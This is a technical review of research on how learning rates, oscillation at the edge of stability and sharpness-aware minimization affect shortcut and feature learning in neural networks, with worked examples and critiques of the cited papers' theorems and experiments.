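Lu and colleagues prove one result for small learning rates and one for large ones. If η is at most m/(6‖u‖²), the loss converges smoothly and the weak response stays at about its initial size. If η is between m/(4‖u‖²) and 2m/(5‖u‖²), the weak signal's part of the output reaches at least δ/4 for at least one class, within a number of steps polynomial in the problem size. This second result assumes that the distance between yf and 1 on examples with the strong signal never falls below δ, which is between 0.2 and 0.8. It therefore assumes lasting oscillation rather than proving it. It also requires the weak signal to be at most 1% as long as the strong one.

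The simulation used 16 training examples, two of which lacked the strong signal, and eight neurons per class. The strong signal had length 2 and the weak one 0.4. At η = 1.2 the output oscillated and the network gradually learned the weak signal, but at η = 0.1 it didn't learn that signal. Over five runs with 32 test examples each, accuracy was 99.38% (one error in 160) with the large rate and 93.75% (ten errors) with the small one. Twenty of the 160 test examples lacked the strong signal, and guessing on those would produce about ten errors.

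For eight neurons and a strong signal of length 2, the theorem covers learning rates from 0.5 to 0.8, so the simulation falls outside its range. The simulation's weak signal, a fifth as long as the strong one, was also far too long for the theorem. More seriously, the theorem's range of learning rates seems incompatible with its assumption of lasting oscillation, at least in the one-example version. Once the network fits the single example using the strong signal, the sharpness is 4‖u‖²/m, which is 2 in these settings. By the stability limit, overshooting can then persist only if η is above 1. Between 0.5 and 0.8, it quickly dies out.

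The simulation doesn't have this problem, because its learning rate of 1.2 is above the limit. Iterating the equations for p and q at that rate makes yf alternate between about 1.30 and 0.53, which leaves a net push of 0.17 per two-step cycle. With r = 0.04, the weak response grows by about 0.8% per cycle, or tenfold in roughly 600 steps. So the mechanism works, though slowly, and the simulation is better evidence for it than the theorem is.

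The network keeps relying on the strong signal throughout. As the weak response grows, less of the output depends on the steep direction, and the sharpness falls. In the one-example version at η = 1.2, steps become stable again once the weak signal supplies about 17% of the output, which removes the push while the strong signal still supplies the other 83%. A weak response of that size is enough to classify an example without the strong signal, but a strong signal that pointed to the wrong class would outweigh it. Lu and colleagues' training and test data never include such a case, so their result is about learning a second feature rather than resisting a misleading one.

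The argument also depends on the squared loss, which penalises a correct answer for being too confident. Under the logistic loss, extra confidence on a correctly classified example always lowers the loss. Training can therefore overshoot only if the easy feature is wrong on some examples, so that relying on it more raises their loss.

### Sky, planes and other things in the sky

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, found groups of images that push against each other in this way. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with full batches and recorded the loss on every training image. The images whose loss changed most in a single step tended to fall into pairs of opposing groups. One pair was planes against a blue sky and other things against a blue sky. One step raised the probability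 of "plane" for all images with sky, and the next lowered it, so the loss of one group rose as the other's fell. These swings grew until the overall loss spiked.

Sky is a shortcut here, the planes are bias-aligned examples, and the other sky images are bias-conflicting ones. Sky produces large activations, so a small change in the weights changes the output on these images a lot, which makes the direction steep. Rosenfeld and Risteski sorted the images into groups by eye, but saw the same pattern in other image networks and in a language model. The pattern appeared in full-batch training, which has no gradient noise, so noise can't be the cause. It also persisted, less regularly, with batches of 128.

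Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest that the oscillation reduces reliance on features like sky. When a step favours the planes, the loss on the other sky images rises and their gradient grows. Those images then dominate the next update, which weakens the link between sky and planes.

This is not enough by itself, because the effect reverses on the other half of the swing. Suppose the network sees only the shortcut, and 10% of examples conflict with it. The pulls balance at a score of log 9, about 2.2, as before. The net pull on the score is 0.06 downwards one unit above the balance point and 0.13 upwards one unit below it. Equal swings around the balance point would therefore strengthen the shortcut on average.

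Their account is more convincing on the size of the activations. Large responses to sky make the valley steep, so shrinking them flattens it and lets training settle. Some of their measurements fit this. They passed a plain sky-coloured block through the ResNet during training and recorded the size of the resulting features, which grew quickly at first, then slowly shrank while the output oscillated. They also compared ordinary steps with very small ones in a VGG-11 network. The two runs looked alike until the edge of stability, after which the features shrank with ordinary steps and kept growing with very small ones.

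This is some of the most direct evidence that step size matters in a real network, since neither run had any gradient noise. But a weaker response to a block of colour doesn't show that the network relied on sky less when classifying images, and a probe might still have detected sky easily. The oscillation also interrupted the decline by bringing the feature back for a while around step 3,000. Their proof covers only a two-layer linear network up to the point where oscillation begins, and in that model the best weight on the opposing signal is zero. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time is useful during training, and they say their model doesn't capture partially useful signals.

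They also point out that some methods that reduce oscillation, such as smoothing the loss, improve accuracy on new data, so oscillation can't always be an advantage.

### When conflicting examples dominate the loss

Barsbey and colleagues found that larger learning rates improved unbiased accuracy on a range of datasets. They attribute this to the effect on examples that conflict with the shortcut. Early in training, the network follows the shortcut and gets these examples wrong. Large learning rates make the weights grow quickly, and with them the scores (logits) for each class. The network then becomes very confident in its wrong answers, and cross-entropy gives these a very high loss.

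Their Proposition 1 describes this for two classes. The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other one. Suppose that the network follows the shortcut, with margin α on aligned examples and −β on conflicting ones, and multiply all scores by k. The two losses are

$$\ell_{\text{aligned}} = \log(1 + e^{-k\alpha}) \approx e^{-k\alpha}, \qquad \ell_{\text{conflicting}} = \log(1 + e^{k\beta}) \approx k\beta$$

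for large k. The loss on aligned examples vanishes exponentially while the loss on conflicting ones keeps growing, so their ratio increases in proportion to ke^(αk). It is as if someone had reweighted the dataset in favour of the conflicting examples.

The loss is not what moves the weights, however. The pull that an example exerts on the score is the slope of its loss, and under the logistic loss this never exceeds 1, however wrong the answer is. With 2.5% conflicting examples and margins of the same size everywhere, the conflicting examples account for these shares:

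| Size of the margins | Share of the loss | Share of the total pull on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.5% |
| 3.7 | 79% | 50% |
| 5 | 95% | 79% |

The middle row is the balance point for this dataset, log 39. Conflicting examples already account for most of the loss there, but the two groups have equal and opposite effects on the shortcut's strength. The shortcut weakens only if the scores go beyond that point. So a high share of the loss from conflicting examples doesn't necessarily mean that the shortcut is losing strength.

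### Whether small steps would do the same

Networks trained with small learning rates also reach large scores, but later. The two propositions describe what happens once the scores are large, whatever the cause, and neither contains a learning rate.

Barsbey and colleagues argue that fast growth matters. In their account, a large learning rate makes the conflicting examples produce strong gradients that discourage the shortcut. Without such strong gradients, a network can memorise those examples and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

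To teach the harder feature, a large learning rate has to put the network on a different path, not just speed up training. As long as steps are small, a lower rate slows the growth of the scores and the memorising by the same factor, so it can't change which happens first.

Large learning rates could teach the harder feature by overshooting. If a network detects only the shortcut, smooth training takes it up to the balance point and stops there. A long step can carry it past that point, and the conflicting examples then push it back hard. Barsbey and colleagues compare these large corrective updates to catapults. Their explanation would then be a more specific version of the one with the sky and the planes. It would also have the same gap, because it would explain why the network returns to the balance point but not why it ends up below it. Gradient noise could also contribute, since it too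 grows with the learning rate and their experiments used small batches.

If the "just later" view is right, small-rate networks should catch up when they train for longer. Barsbey and colleagues checked this on Colored-MNIST, where the digit's colour is again the shortcut. They kept training a ResNet-18 well after it classified every training image correctly, until the loss was below 0.00001. Unbiased accuracy hardly changed with either small or large learning rates. This counts against the "just later" view. It fits their account of memorising, since a network that has memorised the conflicting examples gets almost no gradient from them.

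Their main evidence for the mechanism is that, across learning rates, networks had higher unbiased accuracy when conflicting examples reached a larger peak share of the batch loss during training. This correlation was very strong on several datasets, but the learning rate changed along with the loss share and may have affected accuracy in some other way. A stronger test would keep the learning rate high and limit how much of the loss the conflicting examples can contribute. If the accuracy gain disappeared, their explanation would be much more convincing.

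### What Proposition 2 assumes

In Proposition 2, Barsbey and colleagues treat the network's output as the sum of a core part, a shortcut part and a remainder. They show that as the scores grow, the gradients on the shortcut part become exponentially larger than those on the core part. They conclude that large updates break up the shortcut part and leave the core part intact.

Much of this result follows from the assumptions. The proposition assumes that the core part has settled on a stable rule, so its gradient on conflicting examples is zero. Those examples have the large losses, and only the shortcut part can receive a large gradient from them. This might describe a network that has learned the shapes of the digits but still classifies by colour when the two conflict, though it can't explain how the network learned the shapes. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, by contrast, conflicting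 examples supply half of the pull towards the core feature when the shortcut is at its balance point.

Qiu and colleagues made nearly the opposite assumption in their idealised network, where the shortcut is settled and the core feature is still growing. Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge the difference and defend their own assumption with measurements from a network trained at a high learning rate. In that network, neurons that responded mainly to the digit's class usually kept doing so, while neurons that responded mainly to its colour often didn't. These measurements reasonably support the assumption for the later part of that network's training. They are less useful for explaining why different learning rates have different effects, because the assumption may hold only when the rate is large.

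The proposition also adds up the sizes of the gradients from individual examples without accounting for their directions, although opposing gradients cancel when the optimizer averages over a batch. It doesn't compare the shortcut part with the remainder either. A network can reduce the loss on a conflicting example by weakening the shortcut or by using the remainder to memorise that example, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why large steps favour weakening the shortcut.

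### Equal margins

A different explanation concerns the margins at the end of training. Gradient training on separable data tends towards the classifier that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given size of the weights. Puli and colleagues argued in 2023 that this tendency leads to shortcuts, because a shortcut can increase the margins of most examples without requiring large weights. A classifier with the same margin on every example would not rely on a feature that helps some examples and hurts others. They suggested that large learning rates protect against shortcuts by keeping margins closer to uniform, and reported that networks trained at large rates had more similar average losses on aligned and conflicting examples.

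Barsbey and colleagues found the reverse on two datasets. They divided the average loss on aligned examples by the average loss on conflicting ones, so a ratio of 1 means equal losses. On Colored-MNIST, the ratio was 0.0039 with a small learning rate and 0.0034 with a large one. On Double MNIST, where the shortcut is a brighter second digit next to the one that matters, the ratio was 0.0095 with a small learning rate and 0.0000074 with a large one. The losses were closer to equal with the small learning rate on both datasets, though the difference on Colored-MNIST is too small to mean much.

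They conclude that the uniform-margin explanation doesn't hold across datasets. But the ratio of losses is a poor measure of how even the margins are. When margins are large, the loss is close to e^(−margin), so the ratio depends on the absolute gap between the two margins. Margins of 10 and 5 give a ratio of about 0.0067, while margins of 30 and 20 give about 0.000045, even though the second pair is proportionally more even. Large learning rates make the scores grow, which could lower the ratio without making the margins less even. Comparing the margins after dividing out their overall size would be a fairer test of Puli and colleagues' idea.

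## How sharpness-aware minimization changes each update

Small batches and large learning rates make SGD's steps noisier or larger without changing its update rule. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced SAM, which changes the rule itself.

### One step of SAM

The optimizer first computes the gradient of the batch loss L at the current weights w. It then climbs a distance ρ along that gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, to a temporary point w̃. There it computes the gradient again, on the same batch. Finally it returns to w and applies the second gradient from there:

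$$\tilde w = w + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert \nabla L(w)\rVert}, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde w)$$

SAM divides the gradient by its length, so every uphill step is exactly ρ long. Even late in training, when ordinary gradients have almost vanished, SAM still computes its gradient at a distance ρ from the current weights. Each weight update needs two gradients, which roughly doubles the computation required for training.

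SAM was designed to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights, rather than the loss at the weights themselves, because networks seem to generalise better from flat minima. The uphill step estimates where that highest loss lies using little compute.

However, SAM may work for reasons other than flatness. *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (2026) cites evidence that the sharpness of the final network doesn't consistently predict how well it generalises. Whether flat minima favour shortcuts is a separate question.

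SAM's advantage over SGD also depends on the batch size. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan, 2024) reports that SAM with a single ascent step per batch does no better than SGD in practice unless the batch is small. The variant 1-SAM avoids this by taking a separate ascent step for each example and averaging the resulting gradients. A comparison of SAM with SGD at one batch size may therefore not hold at another.

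### Perturbing only the last layer

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* that SAM's climb temporarily weakens the features the network has already learned well, and that the gradient computed there gives the other features more chance to develop. Their explanation does not refer to flatness.

To study this they use a simplified version, LSAM, which climbs only in the last layer. The second gradient still updates every layer. Suppose that the earlier layers, with weights θ, compute an easy feature Φ_easy and a hard feature Φ_hard, and that the last layer combines them into the score f = v_easy Φ_easy + v_hard Φ_hard. With a label y of +1 or −1 and the logistic loss, one example moves the earlier layers in the direction

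$$-\nabla_\theta \ell = y\;\underbrace{\psi(-yf)}_{\text{example weight}}\;\underbrace{\big(v_{\text{easy}}\nabla_\theta\Phi_{\text{easy}} + v_{\text{hard}}\nabla_\theta\Phi_{\text{hard}}\big)}_{\text{sum of feature gradients}}$$

where ψ is the sigmoid function, as before. The example weight is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. It is close to zero for examples that the network confidently gets right, which is how gradient starvation arises.

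In this expression, the last-layer weights determine the score, and so the example weight. They also multiply the two feature gradients, acting like a separate learning rate for each feature. LSAM replaces them with their temporary values in both places. Springer and colleagues expect this to make the optimizer weight examples more evenly and take a larger step on the hard feature compared with the easy one.

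### The two effects in numbers

Suppose the last-layer weights are (2, 1) and an example with label +1 has features (2, 0.5), with the easy feature listed first. The example's loss falls fastest when the weights move in the direction of the features, so the climb moves them the opposite way. The feature vector has length 2.06, so with ρ = 1 the climb subtracts (0.97, 0.24) from the weights.

| | SGD | LSAM |
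|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weights in the gradient | (2, 1) | (1.03, 0.76) |
| Ratio of hard to easy | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Score | 4.5 | 2.44 |
| Example weight | 0.011 | 0.080 |
| Push on the easy feature | 0.022 | 0.083 |
| Push on the hard feature | 0.011 | 0.061 |

Each push is the example weight multiplied by the last-layer weight. The push on the hard feature grows 5.5-fold and the push on the easy feature 3.8-fold. Most of this growth comes from the example weight, which rises 7.3-fold. The hard feature's own multiplier, the last-layer weight, falls from 1 to 0.76, so it increases the hard feature's step only relative to the easy feature's. Springer and colleagues write that LSAM increases the learning rate of the hard feature, but they plot these multipliers relative to their SGD values on an axis that runs only from 0 to 1.

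Here LSAM strengthens both features, the hard one by a larger factor, so it doesn't unlearn the easy one. The temporary weight on the easy feature would turn negative only if ρ were above about 2.06, and the update would then start to weaken that feature in the earlier layers.

SAM also doesn't change how the last layer divides its update between the features. The second gradient moves the last-layer weights in proportion to the features, 4 to 1 in favour of the easy one, just as SGD does. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that the ratio of the actual last-layer weights hardly changed as they increased ρ, while the ratio of the temporary weights rose. In this account, the improvement comes from what the earlier layers learn.

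The rebalancing also depends on the starting numbers. It happens here because the hard feature is a quarter as strong as the easy one but has half as much last-layer weight. With features (2, 1) the ratio would stay at 0.50, and with features (2, 1.5) it would fall to 0.33. Whether the hard feature gains therefore depends on where training puts the weights as well as on the update rule.

LSAM weights examples more evenly because the climb lowers the score of this well-fitted example by ρ times the length of its feature vector, and lowers the scores of examples with shorter vectors by less. A second example with features a quarter as strong, (0.5, 0.125), has a weight of 0.245 under SGD and 0.352 under LSAM. Its weight relative to the well-fitted example falls from 22 times as large to 4.4 times. Well-fitted examples usually produce the longest feature vectors, so the climb raises their weights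 the most proportionally and they keep contributing to learning for longer.

### A line beside a spiral

Springer and colleagues tested the account on artificial data with four numbers per example. The first two are the coordinates of a point on a straight line, with one class on each half. The other two are the coordinates of a point on one of two interleaved spiral arms, one for each class. Both features always give the correct label. The spiral is harder to learn than the line, and winding its arms more tightly, within a range of 400 to 800 degrees, makes it harder still.

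Their network processes each feature separately, with the other set to zero, and combines them only in the last layer. The spiral feature therefore can't contain information about the line. Its error alone shows how well the network has learned the spiral, so no probe is needed. They trained on 300 points in batches of five.

The networks trained with SGD and LSAM both classified the data perfectly, but the SGD network learned the spiral badly, while the LSAM network learned it well. The error on the spiral fell as ρ increased from zero.

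To find out which of the two effects was responsible, the experimenters trained with SGD but fixed the ratio between the two last-layer weights by hand in one or both parts of the gradient. Fixing it only in the example weight reduced the error on the spiral about as much as fixing it only in the sum of feature gradients. Fixing it in both matched LSAM's performance. This is good evidence that a better ratio causes the improvement, at least in this network. However, the experimenters had to specify which feature was hard, so the intervention doesn't test how reliably SAM finds a better ratio unaided.

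The result held across a range of batch sizes, but LSAM's benefit shrank with very large batches. It also held when Springer and colleagues made the features unreliable, for instance by flipping up to 10% of them so that they indicated the wrong class. They flipped either both features or only the hard one, and didn't try the case that matters most for shortcuts, in which the easy feature is sometimes wrong and the hard one is always right.

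### Which effect matters in deeper networks

Baek and colleagues split the gradient in much the same way to explain why SAM works well despite wrong labels. When 30% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were wrong, SAM's best test accuracy during training was 17 points higher than SGD's. They then applied the 1-SAM perturbation to one part of the gradient at a time, either the example weight or the Jacobian. The Jacobian describes how strongly the output responds to each of the network's weights and corresponds to the sum of feature gradients above.

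In a ResNet-18, perturbing only the Jacobian kept almost all of SAM's benefit, while perturbing only the example weight did slightly better than SGD. A small ReLU network and a two-layer linear network showed the same pattern, but in the spiral experiment the two effects were about equally important.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Baek and colleagues studied wrong labels rather than shortcuts and used ρ = 0.01, at which the example weights may change very little. But their result makes it doubtful that SAM helps deep networks mainly by reweighting examples.

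In a two-layer linear network, the Jacobian part of SAM's update acts approximately as a penalty on the last-layer weights and the size of the internal features. Both also shrank under SAM in a ResNet-18. Smaller weights and features keep the scores lower, so examples that the network already gets right retain some gradient. That would relieve gradient starvation without explicit reweighting. Adding such a penalty to SGD recovered much, but not all, of SAM's benefit.

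### When the easy feature is sometimes wrong

Springer and colleagues compare SAM's reweighting to methods that deliberately give more weight to minority groups, such as the one for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds. Springer and colleagues' measurements suggest that the comparison holds only in some cases. SAM gave more weight to examples that the hard feature fitted poorly, and less to examples that the easy feature fitted poorly. If the shortcut is the easy feature, it fits the bias-conflicting examples poorly, so SAM would give them less weight.

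Baek and colleagues prove that in a linear model, 1-SAM raises the weight of low-loss examples by a larger factor than that of high-loss examples of the same size. This helps when the high-loss examples have wrong labels, because the network then learns those labels more slowly. But while a network still follows a shortcut, the examples that conflict with it are also a small group with high loss, so 1-SAM may slow the learning of those examples too.

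This effect can be large, as the worked example shows. Suppose 2.5% of examples conflict with the shortcut and have features (−2, 0.5), while aligned examples have (2, 0.5). Suppose also that SAM takes its ascent step separately for each example, as in 1-SAM, but only in the last layer. An aligned example's weight then rises from 0.011 to 0.080, while a conflicting example's rises only from 0.971 to 0.996, so the conflicting examples' share of the total weight falls from 69% to 24%. The push on the hard feature still more than doubles, because both groups contribute to it. But the net pull on the last layer's shortcut weight switches from downwards under SGD to upwards.

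This is nearly the opposite of what Barsbey and colleagues propose for large learning rates, where the benefit comes from letting conflicting examples dominate.

The result changes again when the whole batch shares a single climb. In a batch of 16 with the same numbers and one conflicting example, that example dominates the gradient because the network is confidently wrong on it. Its loss rises fastest when the shortcut weight increases, so the climb goes towards the shortcut and the temporary weights become (2.94, 0.67). The ratio of hard to easy falls from 0.50 to 0.23, and the push on the hard feature falls by 40%. Batches without a conflicting example still behave as in the first calculation, as do batches from earlier in training, when the shortcut is weaker and the aligned examples still dominate.

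In the spiral experiment with 10% of both features flipped, about 59% of batches of five contained no example on which the easy feature was wrong, and LSAM still helped. Springer and colleagues used batches of 128 for their experiments on photographs. With 5% conflicting examples, as in Waterbirds, nearly every batch of that size contains several. The mechanism in the spiral experiment may therefore work differently on photographs, at least until the network has fitted the conflicting examples.

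### What balanced probes found

Springer and colleagues compared full SAM with SGD on four image datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, CIFAR-MNIST and FMNIST-MNIST. CelebA contains photographs of faces. The network predicts whether a person's hair is blond or dark, and gender is the usual shortcut because it correlates with hair colour in the training data. CIFAR-MNIST joins a handwritten digit to a picture of an aeroplane or a car, and FMNIST-MNIST joins a digit to a picture of an item of clothing. In both, the digit and the picture always indicate the same label during training.

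They trained balanced probes for both features of each dataset. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the probes' percent error over four runs.

| Dataset | Feature | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour ("easy") | 10.9 ± 1.15 | 8.7 ± 0.51 |
| CelebA | Gender ("hard") | 20.9 ± 0.93 | 15.1 ± 1.10 |
| Waterbirds | Bird ("easy") | 11.7 ± 2.28 | 7.8 ± 0.50 |
| Waterbirds | Background ("hard") | 21.8 ± 0.99 | 19.7 ± 2.00 |
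| CIFAR-MNIST | Digit ("easy") | 0.1 ± 0.02 | 0.1 ± 0.03 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Aeroplane or car ("hard") | 12.7 ± 1.05 | 10.2 ± 0.51 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | Digit ("easy") | 5.8 ± 4.15 | 0.3 ± 0.10 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | Clothing ("hard") | 11.6 ± 1.93 | 10.5 ± 0.36 |

SAM lowered the error for both features in every dataset except CIFAR-MNIST, where the error for the digit was already almost zero. Among the hard features, gender in CelebA improved most clearly, followed by the vehicles in CIFAR-MNIST. The improvements for the background in Waterbirds and the clothing in FMNIST-MNIST were small compared with the variation between runs.

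Springer and colleagues call a feature "hard" if the probe makes more errors on it after training with SGD. By that definition, the usual shortcut is the hard feature in both Waterbirds and CelebA. The network may still learn the hard feature first. On Waterbirds, where the shortcut is the background, Sagawa and colleagues' network followed it almost completely after one pass through the data.

The large improvement on CelebA is therefore in how well the network encodes the shortcut, the opposite of what we would expect if SAM removed shortcuts. SAM also improved the encoding of the core feature in both datasets, and errors for the bird fell by a third. CIFAR-MNIST is closer to the usual idea of a hard core feature beside an easy shortcut. On that dataset, SAM improved the encoding of the harder CIFAR image, while the encoding of the digit stayed the same.

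These results only partly fit the idea that SAM mainly balances features by holding back well-learned ones to help the others. If it did, the hard feature should improve more than the easy one. This happened on CelebA and CIFAR-MNIST, but the easy feature improved more on Waterbirds and FMNIST-MNIST. SAM also slightly lowered ordinary test error on all four datasets, for example from 4.7% to 4.3% on CelebA, so part of the gain may come from better training overall.

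Tuning may also account for some of the difference. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the search for SGD covered four learning rates, while the search for SAM covered 16 combinations of four learning rates and four non-zero values of ρ. This gave SAM more chances to find a good setting. The selected networks may also differ in learning rate, which is thought to affect shortcuts.

### Encoding without evidence on reliance

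The probe errors measure what retraining the last layer could recover, and SAM gives a better starting point for that retraining. The original last layer could still rely mostly on the background.

Springer and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat any particular feature as spurious. An earlier workshop version, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Diversity*, concluded more broadly that SAM learns representations that rely on more diverse features, but the probe results don't establish that the classifier relies on those features.

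The evidence for the mechanism is weaker for photographs than for spirals. Springer and colleagues confirmed that full SAM weights examples more evenly on CelebA and Waterbirds, but they could verify the change in step size only in the spiral experiment. SAM perturbs every layer, so measuring the step for each feature in a real network would require knowing how every layer represents that feature. The researchers suspect that SAM inhibits well-learned features in each layer, but they offer this as an intuition.

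The networks for CelebA and Waterbirds started from ImageNet weights, which may already have encoded gender and background to some degree. The comparison doesn't include a probe of those starting weights, so it doesn't show whether SAM taught the networks more about these features or preserved more of what they already encoded.

### Transfer to other kinds of images

Springer and colleagues also tested transfer on three datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark in which images of the same classes appear in different styles or come from different sources. They trained models on all domains but one, for example on photographs, cartoons and sketches but not paintings. They trained a linear probe on the remaining domain and measured its accuracy there.

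SAM was more accurate in all 12 comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.9 percentage points and by about 1.5 on average. For example, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.5% on OfficeHome's clip-art images and from 89.7% to 92.1% on PACS's cartoons. Springer and colleagues don't report variation between runs for these figures, and SAM again had more settings to choose from. Still, luck alone is unlikely to explain gains in all 12 comparisons.

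These results support the claim that SAM learns features that are useful in other domains. They don't test whether SAM resists shortcuts, because the probe is trained on labelled examples from the new domain and can ignore features that don't work there. The benchmark also doesn't identify which features act as shortcuts.

### Fewer directions, better features

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) found that SAM usually reduced the number of independent directions that account for 99% of the variation in a network's internal features. This seems to conflict with the idea that SAM makes features more diverse. In the middle of one large vision transformer, a common type of image model, the number fell from 387 to 250. In a simple two-layer network, they traced the reduction to neurons that SAM had switched off entirely.

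The two results can both be true. A probe for bird or background needs only one suitable direction, and 250 directions are more than enough for both. But we can't say that SAM enriches a network's features in general. It may improve a few features that predict the label while removing many others, and a probe for two chosen features wouldn't detect the loss.

The probes on the four image datasets also don't show when during training SAM improves a feature, and theoretical results disagree on whether SAM learns features more evenly at all. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) derive that SAM learns features more evenly early in training for a simplified language-model architecture. But Chang and Khanna (2025) conclude in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* that SAM strengthens simplicity bias.

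## The order in which sharpness-aware minimization learns features

Two more theoretical papers track feature learning step by step in networks simple enough to analyse. In both, SAM holds back the dominant feature early in training, but this doesn't always change the result of training.

### A smaller gap early in training

*Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) compares SAM with full-batch gradient descent in a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same neurons to every patch of an input. Each example has three patches. One contains the hard feature, a weak signal that always gives the right label. Another contains the easy feature, a stronger signal that always gives the right label when present but is missing from some examples. The third is random noise. The network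 cubes each neuron's response to each patch and sums the results.

Let a be the best neuron's alignment with the easy feature, and b the best alignment with the hard one. Early in training, while the network is still unsure about every example, a step of gradient descent gives roughly

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + c\,\eta\,qE^3 a_t^2, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t + c\,\eta\,H^3 b_t^2$$

where E and H are the strengths of the easy and hard features, q is the share of examples that contain the easy one, and c is a constant. The main simulation used E = 1, H = 0.2 and q = 0.9. With equal alignments, the easy feature then grows about 112 times as fast as the hard one.

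SAM computes the squared terms from the alignments after its climb, which shrinks the easy alignment far more than the hard one. If the climb reduces a by 10%, the squared term falls by 19%, while b falls by less than 0.1%. The easy feature's advantage then drops from about 112 to 91, which is nowhere near enough to change the order. Nguyen and colleagues prove that SAM also learns the easy feature while the hard one is still close to its starting level.

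The main theorem says that the gap between the two alignments is smaller under SAM than under gradient descent at every step of an early phase, assuming a small ρ, a small learning rate and a head start for the easy feature. On its own, this result is weaker than it sounds, because the proof also shows that SAM learns both features more slowly, and a network that merely lagged behind gradient descent would also have a smaller gap at any given step.

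Two other results are harder to explain as a delay. At the same weights, the hard feature makes up a larger share of SAM's gradient than of the ordinary gradient. In the simulation, the easy feature began growing quickly around step 250 with gradient descent and around step 450 with SAM. Yet from about step 500, SAM was ahead on the hard feature while still behind on the easy one.

Neither feature is a shortcut in the sense used here, because the easy feature is sometimes missing but never points to the wrong class. Nguyen and colleagues state that they study accuracy on data like the training data.

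### Repeating the harder examples

If SAM helps by evening out the features, changing the data might do the same for ordinary training. Nguyen and colleagues prove that strengthening the hard feature by a suitable factor makes one step of gradient descent balance the features as one step of SAM does. Nobody can strengthen a single feature in real photographs, so their method, USEFUL, repeats examples instead. It trains a network for a few epochs (about eight on CIFAR-10), splits each class into two clusters according to the network's outputs, and duplicates the examples in the cluster with the higher average loss. It then restarts training from the initial weights.

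In the artificial data, duplicating the 10% of examples that lack the easy feature would leave H unchanged and lower q from 0.9 to 0.82. This is not quite what the theorem describes, but it also narrows the easy feature's advantage, by about 9%.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, test error was 5.07% for SGD, 4.79% for SGD with USEFUL, 4.23% for SAM and 4.04% for SAM with USEFUL. USEFUL alone gave about a third of SAM's improvement. It also lowered sharpness from 53.8 to 41.8, a little under a third of the reduction from SAM, which reached 12.4. It is therefore hard to tell whether the improvement came from more even feature learning or a flatter minimum. Duplicating random images helped less, so the extra training steps don't account for the gain.

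Waterbirds is the only dataset in the paper with a spurious feature. Nguyen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on it from scratch and tested it on balanced data, where SAM improved performance by 6.21% and USEFUL by 5.8%. USEFUL's gain may come simply from duplicating the images with high loss after five passes, which probably include many birds on the wrong background. Duplicating those raises the share of bias-conflicting examples. SAM was applied to the original data, so its gain is better evidence about the optimizer. However, that gain is a single average, with no worst-group accuracy or probe to show what changed.

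### Minor features first

Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, found a stranger effect in an even simpler model, the diagonal linear network. Each input number has its own chain of weights, with one weight per layer, and the chains never mix. The output is the sum of β_j x_j, where x_j is the jth input and its coefficient β_j is the product of the weights in its chain. Adding layers changes how training moves the coefficients, but not which functions the network can compute.

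With one layer, SAM ends up with the same relative coefficients as gradient descent on almost every linearly separable dataset, whatever the radius and starting weights. If there is only one training example, it also follows the same path, because the gradient always points along that example's features and SAM's ascent step changes only the gradient's length.

With two layers, the gradient on a weight is the strength of its feature multiplied by the partner weight in the other layer. The climb changes the partner weight, and it changes it more for strong features than for weak ones. Moon and colleagues work this out for a single example with label +1 and features of strength μ₁ < μ₂ < … < μ_d. All weights start at the same positive value, and the two layers stay equal, so β_j = w_j². Each coefficient then grows as

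$$\frac{d\beta_j}{dt} = r_j\,\beta_j, \qquad r_j = 2\mu_j\left(1 - \frac{\rho\mu_j}{n}\right), \qquad n = \sqrt{2\sum_k \mu_k^2 w_k^2}$$

The norm n is the length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights. (Time is rescaled to leave out the slope of the loss, which affects how fast the network moves along its path but not the path itself.)

Gradient descent corresponds to ρ = 0, where the growth rate is 2μ and the strongest feature always grows fastest. The bracket is SAM's correction, and it slows strong features most. With this correction, the growth rate is a parabola in μ that peaks at n/(2ρ), so the feature whose strength is closest to that value grows fastest. As the weights grow, n grows with them, and the peak moves from weak features to strong ones. In one simulation with five features, of strengths 4 to 8, each feature in turn had the largest coefficient,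 from the weakest to the strongest.

### Three outcomes from three starting points

With two features of strengths 1 and 2, ρ = 1 and all weights starting at 0.8, n starts at √6.4, or about 2.53. The weak feature then grows at a rate of 2 × (1 − 1/2.53) = 1.21 and the strong one at 4 × (1 − 2/2.53) = 0.84. The two rates are equal when n reaches 3, and after that the strong feature grows faster. At n = 5, the weak feature's rate is 1.6 and the strong feature's is 2.4.

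Other starting weights lead to different outcomes:

| Starting weight | n at the start | Growth rate, weak feature | Growth rate, strong feature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | −0.11 | −4.43 | Both coefficients shrink to zero |
| 0.8 | 2.53 | 1.21 | 0.84 | The weak feature grows faster, then the strong one |
| 1.0 | 3.16 | 1.37 | 1.47 | The strong feature grows faster throughout |

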